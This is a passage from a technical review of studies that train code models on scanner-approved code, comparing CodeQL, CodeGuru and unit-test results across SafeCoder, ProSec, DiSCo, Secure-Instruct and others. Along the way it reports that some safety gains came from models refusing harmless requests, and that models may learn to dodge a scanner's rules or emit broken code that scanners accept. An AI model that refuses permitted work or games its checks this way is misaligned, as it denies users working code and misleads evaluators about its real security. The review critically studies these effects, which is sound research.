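The fine-tuning stage made almost no difference on CWEval, the only security test in the table that also requires the program to work. Every score on its Python tasks is a multiple of 4%, which suggests there are 25 tasks. If so, the 14B model went from passing 12 tasks to passing 13, and the 32B model stayed at 10. A test this small could easily miss a real improvement of 10 or even 20 points, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning failed, but it leaves scanner verdicts as almost all the evidence for the fine-tuning stage.

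The CodeLMSec results are stronger evidence than the other scanner scores because CodeQL was not used to select the answers. CodeQL and CodeGuru also tend to report different problems. When Liu and colleagues ran both on code from several models, CodeQL most often reported CWE-563, a variable that is assigned but never used, while CodeGuru most often reported weak cryptography and command injection. A model that had only learned to avoid triggering CodeGuru's rules would probably have improved less when tested with CodeQL.

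Refusals can inflate a model's security score, because an answer without code gives a scanner nothing to flag. SafeCoder, a training method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but only 20% on CWEval, and they concluded that its safety came largely from refusals. After fine-tuning, their own 32B model answered 62.5% of a set of harmless requests that look like requests for attack tools, down from 84.4%, so part of its 42-point gain on CodeLMSec could come from refusals. The 14B model answered slightly more of those requests after fine-tuning, so refusals are a less likely explanation for its 15-point gain.

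Another of their tests, XSCode, counts refusals as failures. It has 589 short, harmless programming requests that contain security-related keywords, and an answer succeeds only if it contains code that CodeGuru accepts. The fine-tuning stage changed the 14B model's success rate from 83.9% to 84.7% and the 32B model's from 86.6% to 84.6%. Training on approved answers therefore made very little difference on requests that weren't designed to provoke vulnerable code.

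#### How closely the model copied the filter

After fine-tuning on the model's own CodeGuru-approved answers, the share of CyberSecEval answers rated insecure fell from about 35% to about 32% at both model sizes, a relative drop of roughly a tenth. CodeGuru would have flagged none of the fine-tuned model's code if the model had copied its approved answers exactly on tasks like those in training.

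Programming language explains some of the gap. CyberSecEval covers eight languages, but the security training was in Python. On the Python prompts, the 32B model's insecure share fell by about a third, from 25.4% to 16.8%. In the other seven languages, its score changes ranged from −1.6 to +4.8 points. The final model improved in all eight, so secure coding habits can carry over to other languages, but fine-tuning alone transferred few of them.

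The earlier calculations of what remains after scanner filtering assumed that the model would copy its training data exactly or halfway. One round of fine-tuning produced less than halfway copying as measured by the scanner, even in the language the fine-tuning covered.

#### Hints as a rival explanation

The model had the relevant security rules in its prompt when it wrote its candidate answers, but the fine-tuning examples left them out. For a task that runs a user-configured shell command, the prompt also included vulnerable code with the flagged line identified, along with an instruction to review each planned part of the answer for risks.

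The improvement could therefore come mainly from the hints. Suppose that a model writes secure code 60% of the time without hints and 90% of the time with them, and that keeping only the answers the scanner accepts raises the secure share to 93%. Fine-tuning on those answers would make the model safer, but the scanner would account for only 3 of the 33 points between 60% and 93%. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to also train a model on hinted answers that no scanner had checked, and the published comparisons don't include one.

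The evaluation prompt for every model, including the untrained ones, contained a warning that static analyzers would check all the code in its answer. The warning was the same before and after training, so the comparison is fair. But the scores come from models that had just been reminded about scanners, and the models may write less careful code for a user who doesn't include that reminder.

### Preferring repairs to flagged programs

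ProSec trains a model to prefer its own scanner-approved repairs to the flagged originals. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3-mini and CodeLlama-7B, and used Claude 3.5 Haiku to write the security-sensitive tasks. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so two GPUs were enough.

The security test was PurpleLlama, whose 694 prompts cover 38 combinations of programming language and weakness. The functional scores below come from HumanEval-Multi, a set of ordinary coding problems in several languages.

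| Model | Flagged, before | Flagged, after | Problems solved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% | 33.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0% | 26.0% | 24.9% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.0% | 39.2% | 11.3% | 14.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 52.6% | 45.4% | 34.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.1% | 40.7% | 44.5% | 53.5% |

The flagged share fell for all five models, and the functional score rose for four of them. Results were similar on a second set of ordinary problems, so the drop in alerts didn't come from a general loss of programming ability. But no unit tests checked the repairs used in training or the answers to the security prompts. A model could therefore solve as many ordinary problems as before and still write broken code on security-related tasks.

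One of the ablations shows that the flagged share can be misleading. The version trained with too few ordinary examples, described earlier, had by far the fewest alerts, with 5.9% of its code flagged, compared with 27.5% for a version trained with three times as many ordinary examples. However, the version with fewer alerts also solved far fewer ordinary problems.

#### A check by other scanners

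The analyzer that selected the repairs apparently also produced the scores. Liu and colleagues partially checked the results by applying ProSec to their 14B Qwen model and evaluating it with their own tests. The share of code that CodeGuru classified as secure on CyberSecEval rose from 64.9% to 75.5%, and the share that CodeQL classified as secure on CodeLMSec rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. The CWEval score rose from 48% to 56%, probably two more tasks out of 25, and both functional scores improved by more than two points.

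The insecure share on CyberSecEval fell by 30% in relative terms, close to the 34% fall for Phi-3-mini under the analyzer used in training. The two results come from different models, but they suggest that most of what the models learned was not specific to one scanner's rules. This is probably the best evidence in the five studies that training a model on its own scanner-approved code does more than reduce that scanner's alerts. However, CodeGuru and CodeQL are still scanners, with many of the same blind spots, and it is unclear whether the training pairs came from the Qwen model itself or from the set that Xu and colleagues had published.

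#### Why not simply keep what the scanner accepts

Xu and colleagues considered a simpler design, ordinary rejection sampling with a scanner, in which the preferred program would be any answer to the task that raised no alert. They decided against it because an unflagged program may have avoided the risky part of the task.

Their example is a Python program that lists the files in a folder. A careless version inserts the folder's name into a shell command, as `list_folder` did earlier, and a secure version passes the name as a separate argument. But the model may also write a program that runs a fixed command with no user input. The scanner raises no command injection alert for that version, and a model trained on it learns nothing about handling user-supplied names.

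The fixed command would fail a unit test that used a different folder. The objection therefore applies mainly to pipelines without tests, such as ProSec, and is another reason to require each program to pass both the scanner and the unit tests.

#### The same pairs, trained four ways

How much a model learns from scanner-approved code also depends on the training method. Xu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on their preference data with four loss functions and tested each resulting model on a sample of the security prompts. The scanner flagged 40.8% of the outputs before training, about 34% or 35% after training with two of the methods, and about 25% or 26% with the other two. The better two methods therefore reduced the flagged share by more than twice as much, using the same scanner. Xu and colleagues tuned the settings of their preferred method more thoroughly, which may account for part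 of the difference.

Training on fixes that programmers had made in real projects lowered the flagged share to 33.1%, while training on the same number of the model's own repairs lowered it to 28.9%. The comparison is biased towards the model's repairs, because the analyzer that produced these scores had already approved them. Still, it gives no evidence that a model's own code is a worse source of security examples than code from people.

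Instead of training the model, a developer can have it repair each program when a user requests one. Without the extra training, Phi-3-mini had an alert rate of 26.3% when given up to five attempts to clear its alerts, and 19.4% when given up to ten. The trained model had a rate of 25.0% on its first attempt. Training therefore saved several rounds of scanning per request, but a developer willing to run up to ten rounds would see fewer alerts without it.

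### Training against the model's own continuations

In Tree-like Self-Play, the model's own code is used only as the bad example. Chen and colleagues started from secure, human-written code, including 1,353 C and C++ functions taken from projects after their developers had fixed a vulnerability. A language model marked where an unsafe choice was most likely in each function. For example, in a function that copies text with `strncpy`, which limits the length, the mark would come just before that call, where a careless programmer might write `strcpy`.

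The model being trained then continued the function from the marked place. Training made the original version more likely and the model's continuation less likely. The updated model then wrote new continuations for the next iteration. To check the marks, two security experts labelled 15% of the functions. The language model's marks agreed with the experts' consensus (kappa 0.86) almost as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.89).

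No scanner or test checks whether a continuation is insecure, so training also discourages continuations that are safe but different. The method therefore only loosely resembles a scanner gate, but its comparisons help show what a model learns from its own mistakes.

CodeQL scanned CodeLlama-7B's answers to 121 security-sensitive Python prompts. The share without alerts was 55.0% before training and 57.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on secure code. A version of the method that also trained the model against its own output, but without the marked places, reached 69.6%, and the full method reached 75.8%.

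Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from contrasting secure code with the model's own. The marks added 6.2 points, or 7 to 8 prompts, and also seem to have preserved the model's programming ability. Given ten attempts at each ordinary problem, the model solved 55.1% of them before training, 54.7% after the full method and 44.9% after training without the marks.

This suggests that a developer with a scanner wastes useful information by throwing away flagged programs. But the case for pairing depends on the pairs being correct, and a large share of the alerts were false on many of the Python programs described earlier.

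#### The 32% figure

Chen and colleagues report that the method reduces vulnerabilities by 32% in categories of weakness that the model hadn't seen in training. They trained on C and C++ code covering 110 categories and tested on 150 samples from 40 others. For these languages, a language model counted the vulnerabilities.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on secure code | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
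| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 32 |

The 32% matches a drop from 50 to 34, so it seems to compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning on one model. Compared with the untrained models, the reductions are 47%, 13% and 14%, which average close to the 24.5% in the paper's abstract. For the two Qwen models, the method removed only four and five vulnerabilities, differences that chance could easily produce. The CodeLlama result is much less likely to be due to chance, but it depends on a single model judge.

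Standard fine-tuning on secure code raised the number of flaws for both Qwen models, from 30 to 58 in one case. Both models also became much better at ordinary programming problems. The counts don't adjust for how much of the code works, so they may have risen because the models wrote longer or more complete programs, with more places for a flaw.

The paper reports 115 vulnerabilities for CodeLlama-7B before training and 94 after, both on a test in C and C++ and on a test in four other languages. One of the two sets of counts is probably mislabelled, so these results are also hard to interpret.

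The method worked best where the unsafe choice and its consequence were close together in the code, as in cross-site scripting or an unchecked return value. It did poorly on code that reads past the end of a buffer or uses memory after releasing it. Scanners also tend to miss flaws that can only be found by following memory or data across many steps, so combining the method with scanners may not fix this weakness.

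### Rewarding the tests, the scanner or both

Yao and colleagues come closest to comparing a test gate with a double gate. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They rewarded one version of each model for code that passed unit tests alone, and another for code that passed both the tests and their detector. They used two sets of tasks. SafeSQL covers database queries, with 339 tasks for training and 85 for evaluation. SecCodePLT+ covers a wider range of weaknesses, with 655 tasks for training and 164 for evaluation.

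Their results give the share of tasks with a working program and the share with a program that both works and raises no alert. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of working programs that the detector accepted:

| Tasks and model | Before training | Rewarded for tests only | Rewarded for tests and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SecCodePLT+** | | | |
| 0.5B | 29% | 12% | 68% |
| 3B | 39% | 27% | 82% |
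| 7B | 37% | 37% | 81% |
| **SafeSQL** | | | |
| 0.5B | 49% | 3% | 91% |
| 3B | 45% | 7% | 100% |
| 7B | 91% | 4% | 100% |

Training on tests alone lowered the accepted share in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the 7B model on SecCodePLT+ solved far more tasks after training, but the accepted share stayed the same. This is exactly what the formula from Song and colleagues predicts for a filter that doesn't check security.

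On SafeSQL, the detector accepted 50 of the 7B model's 55 working programs before training, but only 3 of 74 after training on tests alone. A likely reason is that joined queries pass the tests more reliably than ones with placeholders, as in the `find_user` example, so reinforcement learning keeps favouring them.

Compared with training on tests alone, adding the detector to the reward slightly lowered the share of tasks the largest model solved, from 87.1% to 85.9% on SafeSQL and from 78.0% to 75.6% on SecCodePLT+. The smallest model's share fell more, from 73.2% to 58.5% on SecCodePLT+. A reward from the detector alone kept alerts very low, but the 7B model solved only 34.1% of SecCodePLT+ tasks.

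These figures don't establish how much safer the code became, because the same detector supplied both the training reward and the evaluation score. At least one example looks like a real fix. Early in training on SafeSQL, the 0.5B model inserted user input directly into its query. It later switched to placeholders while the query's logic was still wrong, and corrected the logic afterward.

Yao and colleagues also trained models with security tests in place of the detector. On SecCodePLT+, the detector accepted 47.0% of the answers from the 7B model trained with security tests and 82.9% from the one trained with the detector. They took this as support for program analysis, but a model trained with the detector has an advantage when the detector is also used to evaluate it. Scoring both models on the security tests would have made the comparison fairer. The detector-trained model also solved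 more tasks, 75.6% compared with 63.4%, and the choice of security measure can't explain that difference.

Fine-tuning on filtered samples would probably produce smaller changes than these, both good and bad, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. It suggests that a test gate alone can make working code less secure, and that adding a security check can prevent this without much loss of function, at least in larger models and when the same check is used to measure security.

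*SecureCodeRL* combined unit tests with Bandit on a much smaller scale, using DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and competitive-programming problems. It evaluated each model on only 20 prompts. Bandit found nothing in any of the programs, even those from the model before reinforcement learning, so the security part of the reward had nothing to improve. The best version passed at least one test on one of the 20 prompts. On similar problems, three larger models had produced code without security findings 96.3% to 99.7% of the time, so such problems are a poor choice for measuring a scanner's effect.

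## Results of training on scanner-checked code from other sources

Several studies have trained models on scanner-checked programs written by people or other models. They test whether training on scanner-approved code makes a model's code safer, an effect that self-training with a scanner filter also depends on. But a human programmer or a stronger model can supply secure techniques that the trained model would rarely use, whereas filtering a model's own code can only select from what it already writes. Most of these studies also pair each flaw with its fix in the training data, so any gain may come from that contrast rather than from the filter.

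### Where the examples came from

In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected fixes that programmers had made in public projects and used them for SafeCoder, the training method that scored poorly in two later evaluations described above.

He and colleagues started with more than 145 million changes to projects on GitHub. A keyword search and a limit of 40 lines and two files per change left about 150,000 candidates. CodeQL could analyze about 25,000 of these and usually failed on the others because of missing libraries. A change counted as a confirmed fix only if CodeQL raised an alert for a type of weakness before the change and none afterward. Only 1,211 of the analyzed samples, or 4.9%, qualified. The researchers then removed some examples of two overrepresented weaknesses, cleaned the data and kept 465 examples.

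The other 95% may include genuine fixes for flaws that CodeQL misses, since it can confirm a fix only for a flaw it can detect. He and colleagues added 803 pairs that researchers had checked by hand for an earlier project, so CodeQL had verified only 37% of the final security examples.

*HexaCoder* (Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues, 2024) used repaired programs instead. GPT-4 had one attempt to repair each of 2,042 programs that older models had written and CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL raised no alert on 1,776 of the repaired versions (87%). In a smaller trial with 30 programs for each of five weaknesses, about 42% of the programs passed CodeQL after GPT-4 repaired them without help, 63% when it was given CodeQL's report, and 84% when it was also given a hint about the usual fix.

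No one tested whether the repaired programs still worked. One published example is a C function that reads a number and returns twice that number. The repaired version stops the whole program if the number is too large, which prevents an overflow but could be a serious problem for a server that calls the function.

*Secure-Instruct* had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,560 deliberately vulnerable programs. CodeQL and SonarQube agreed on the flaw in only 475 of them. The models then wrote five repairs for each, and 856 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs remained after another scan and the removal of near-copies of test tasks. Asking the same models directly for secure code produced 15,600 programs that passed both scanners. Generating these secure programs cost about $224 in model fees.

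*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiSCo, a set of about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs. GPT-4o wrote both programs in each pair, along with the task and an explanation of the difference. CodeQL or Bandit flagged 37.4% of the supposedly secure solutions. After GPT-4o revised them once using the scanners' reports, the share fell to 12.7%. The training set included the programs that were still flagged.

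### One model on four tests

All these methods lowered the number of alerts. The largest model that Hajipour and colleagues trained, a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, produced 117 flagged programs on one benchmark, down from 522, and solved slightly more ordinary programming problems. The SafeCoder study by He and colleagues included a control, the same models trained on ordinary instructions without the security examples. Across six models, CodeQL rated 59% to 70% of the control models' code as secure, compared with 89% to 93% after SafeCoder training. Scores on ordinary programming problems fell by one to three points.

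How large the gain looks depends heavily on the test. Three of the studies evaluated CodeLlama-7B, and two of them also tested the SafeCoder version that He and colleagues had released. The table shows the share of its code that scanners flagged:

| Test | Scanners | Original model | SafeCoder | Method from the study that ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder's 60 scenarios | CodeQL | 43.0% | 8.8% | SafeCoder itself |
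| CWEBench | CodeQL | 52.4% | 39.4% | 30.2% (*Secure-Instruct*) |
| SecurityEval | CodeQL and Bandit | 55.6% | 51.7% | 15.6% (DiSCo) |
| LLMSecEval | CodeQL and Bandit | 47.8% | 69.2% | 20.8% (DiSCo) |

SafeCoder removed most of the alerts on its developers' own test but far fewer on CWEBench, and it made the model worse on LLMSecEval. This is probably partly because He and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, while Saqib and colleagues counted every alert. Another likely reason is that He and colleagues included a test scenario for every combination of weakness and language in the training examples they collected.

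DiSCo also scored the last two tests with the scanners whose reports guided its repairs. On SecurityEval, the scanners flagged 53.2% of GPT-4o's code, even when the prompt mentioned security, but only 11.4% of the code from a StarCoder2 model trained on GPT-4o's revised examples. The StarCoder2 model may have learned to write safer code from those revisions, or to avoid the patterns that CodeQL and Bandit flag. It also solved only 38.9% of ordinary programming problems, compared with 87.7% for GPT-4o.

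### Where security tests agree with the scanner

*Secure-Instruct* is the only one of these studies that also ran security tests on its trained models, using CWEval, the 119-task benchmark described earlier. The table compares CodeQL's results on CWEBench with the CWEval results for models trained on the 15,600 secure programs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Secure by CodeQL, before | After | Passed security tests, before | After | Passed both kinds of test, before | After |
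|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6 | 69.8 | 17.8 | 33.7 | 8.9 | 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5 | 66.4 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8 | 57.0 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4 | 67.5 | 16.2 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

All four models improved by 8 to 22 points when measured with CodeQL, but only two improved on the security tests. StarCoder-1B gained 12 points with CodeQL but scored slightly lower on the tests.

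The result for CodeLlama-7B is the best evidence in this group that training on scanner-checked code can remove real flaws. The model passed the security tests on the equivalent of 19 more tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance. Some of the gain came from writing working code more often, since broken code also fails security tests. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the model's score on ordinary problems rose by about 40% in relative terms, while the share of programs that passed both the functional and the security tests more than doubled. Mistral-7B's gain is equivalent to about nine tasks and is less certain.

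The SafeCoder models did no better on CWEval than the originals. The share of programs that passed both kinds of test fell from 8.9% to 7.1% for CodeLlama-7B and from 12.5% to 11.5% for Mistral-7B. CodeQL had rated the same two models 13 and 9 points more secure than the originals on CWEBench.

CodeQL's verdicts on CWEBench may still be accurate. The researchers read 291 programs that CodeQL had rated as secure and found no vulnerabilities, which suggests that fewer than about 1% of such programs were vulnerable. In the hand-labelled study by Firouzi and Ghafari, 32% of the programs that CodeQL accepted were vulnerable. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since many CWEBench scenarios are adapted from examples in CodeQL's repository, where its rules should work well. A model can therefore become safer on flaws that CodeQL recognizes, and human readers can confirm the improvement,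 even if the model is no safer on a broader set of tasks.

### A check by hand, on familiar tasks

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, published in May 2026, trained four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on secure examples that the researchers wrote and checked with CodeQL. It compared the results with three ways of prompting for secure code.

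Training lowered the number of programs with a detected weakness by 63% to 68%, depending on the model. The best prompting method, in which the model first wrote its own security instructions, lowered it by 40% to 54% for the same models. The reduction from training ranged from 41% in Java to 87% in Go. In Python, prompting did as well as training for GPT-4.1 and slightly better for o4-mini.

These percentages are weak evidence of how the models would do on new tasks. The training examples were secure solutions to the same ten scenarios that the researchers used for testing, so a model could score well by memorizing them. The study also reports no functional tests.

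The manual check mentioned earlier should in principle make these results more reliable than CodeQL's verdicts alone. However, one of the published examples shows how much such a check can miss. In condensed form, it is a Go function that accepts an uploaded PDF:

```go
file, header, err := r.FormFile("pdf")
filePath := filepath.Join("./uploads", header.Filename)
out, err := os.Create(filePath)
io.Copy(out, file)
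```

The scenario was designed to test whether a model checks the type of an uploaded file (CWE-434). This function doesn't, and would save any file. Yet the paper labels it only with path traversal (CWE-22) and reports no detections of CWE-434 in the original models' code for this scenario. The path traversal label is doubtful because Go has stripped folder names from uploaded file names since version 1.17, released in 2021, which blocks the usual attack.

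Path traversal made up a third of the weaknesses found in the original models' Go code. If many of those findings were false alarms like this one, part of the 87% improvement in Go came from removing them. The paper names one person who did the checking and gives no measure of agreement with a second reader, so its check is weaker than the hand labels Firouzi and Ghafari used.

### What repair and dropping each contributed

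Most of these studies lack a control model trained without the filter. He and colleagues did not train a model on their unconfirmed fixes, and Hajipour and colleagues did not train one on GPT-4's unchecked repairs. *Secure-Instruct* has no version trained on code the scanners hadn't checked.

Saqib and colleagues came closest. They trained StarCoder2 on four versions of DiSCo, then measured the share of its SecurityEval code that the scanners flagged and the share of ordinary programming problems it solved:

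| Version of the training data | Secure examples flagged | Model's code flagged | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round of repair | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One round, then remaining flagged examples dropped | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three rounds of repair | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

Repairing the examples cut the model's alerts by almost two thirds. Dropping the examples that were still flagged made no difference to security and slightly lowered the share of problems the model solved. Two further rounds of repair didn't help either. Saqib and colleagues found that the extra rounds led GPT-4o to write overcomplicated code.

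Repair had already removed most of the alerts, so this only partly tests dropping. For a full test, Saqib and colleagues would also have needed to drop all the flagged examples, 37.4% of the set, before any repair. Dropping may matter less in preference training than in ordinary fine-tuning. A preference pair can still teach the model something useful if the preferred program has an unrelated flaw, as long as it fixes the flaw in the rejected one. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model would learn to write the flawed program.

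### Contrast pairs and training on the changed tokens

Contrast pairs helped in some studies but not in others. SafeCoder trains on both versions of a program and counts only the tokens that differ between them. For the secure version, the loss is

−Σ log p(t)

summed over the changed tokens t, where p(t) is the probability the model gives to each one. For the vulnerable version, it is

−Σ log(1 − p(t))

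which grows when the model considers the vulnerable token likely. In one training example, the versions differ only in the length of an encryption key, 2048 bits in one and 1024 in the other. The model therefore learns to raise the probability of `2048` and lower that of `1024`, and nothing else in the program affects the update.

When He and colleagues left out the vulnerable versions, the share of code that CodeQL rated as secure fell from 92.1% to 87.0% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 79.0% for Phi-2. Training on all the tokens instead of just the changed ones lowered the share to about 80% for both models.

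*Secure-Instruct* found no clear benefit from training on pairs. On CWEBench, models trained on pairs scored within three points of models trained only on secure programs, with training sets of about the same size. The training methods also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that training only on approved programs doesn't always lower scores much.

For DiSCo, restricting training to the tokens that differ between the insecure and secure programs mattered more than using pairs of programs. Saqib and colleagues' method, localized preference optimization, applies the same kind of preference loss as *PROSEC* but only to the changed tokens, and adds a small term that rewards the rest of the secure program. Scanners flagged 31.6% of StarCoder2's code after ordinary fine-tuning on the secure examples, 32.0% after preference training on all the tokens, and 11.4% after the localized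 version.

The added term keeps the model from passing the scanners with broken code. Without it, only 8.0% of the code was flagged, but the model solved 27.4% of ordinary problems instead of 38.9%. Saqib and colleagues report that a model trained only on the changed tokens tends to write code that is incoherent or doesn't parse, which scanners can wrongly classify as secure.

Hajipour and colleagues also changed how the model writes code after training. Their repairs often needed an extra library, such as one that makes text safe to display on a web page, so they had the trained model complete the list of libraries at the top of the program before writing the rest. In a test with a small model, CodeQL flagged 281 of the original model's Python programs, 174 after training, and 81 after training with the two-step method. The two-step method didn't help the original model, and CodeQL flagged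 291 of the programs it wrote that way.

### Weaknesses absent from the training data

A scanner-filtered training set covers only some weaknesses, and training with SafeCoder mostly did not make models safer on the others. On weaknesses missing from the training data, the share of code rated as secure fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B, barely changed for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2, and rose from 57.7% to 67.4% for Mistral-7B. The SafeCoder paper reports no significant improvement.

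Saqib and colleagues had much better results with DiSCo, which covers 431 types of weakness to SafeCoder's 25. They removed every example of a weakness that appeared in two of their benchmarks and trained StarCoder2 on the rest. The share of the model's SecurityEval code that was flagged fell from 56.3% to 16.6%, close to the 11.4% it reached with the full set.

Training on broader data may teach a model more general habits. But entries in the CWE catalogue overlap, so removing the examples for one CWE number can leave examples of nearly the same weakness in the training set. The scores again came from CodeQL and Bandit.

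### Sonar's claim for SonarSweep

Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, sells SonarSweep, a service that cleans code before developers use it to train models. Sonar claims that models trained on the cleaned code produce up to 67% fewer security vulnerabilities than models trained on unfiltered data. This is closer to a direct comparison of filtered and unfiltered training data than the main results of the five studies above.

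The 67% figure comes from Sonar, the seller, and "up to" means it is the best result, so the typical reduction could be much smaller. If Sonar repaired flawed programs as well as removing them, the reduction combines both effects, and the DiSCo results suggest that repair could account for most of it. If SonarQube counted the vulnerabilities, the figure measures a reduction in SonarQube's alerts, which may differ from the reduction in actual vulnerabilities. Until someone outside Sonar repeats the comparison with security tests, the figure is weak evidence that a scanner filter makes a model safer.

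### The five studies compared

Only the CodeLlama-7B result in *Secure-Instruct* has clear support from security tests.

| Study | Source of the code | Filter | Judge of security | Effect of filtering isolated? | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (SafeCoder) | Programmers' fixes in public projects | CodeQL for 465 examples, people for 803 | CodeQL | No, combined with contrast pairs | None; no gain on CWEval's security tests |
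| Hajipour and colleagues (HexaCoder) | GPT-4's repairs of older models' programs | CodeQL | CodeQL | No, combined with repair; two-step generation measured separately | None |
| *Secure-Instruct* | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CodeQL and SonarQube | CodeQL and security tests | No unfiltered version; pairs compared with secure code alone | Clear for CodeLlama-7B, weaker for Mistral-7B, none for the other two models |
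| Saqib and colleagues (DiSCo) | GPT-4o | CodeQL and Bandit, mainly to guide repairs | CodeQL and Bandit | Partly; dropping tested only after repair | None |
| *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* | Researchers' own examples | CodeQL | CodeQL, a custom script and a manual check | No unfiltered version; prompting tested separately | Partial, from a manual check on the training scenarios |
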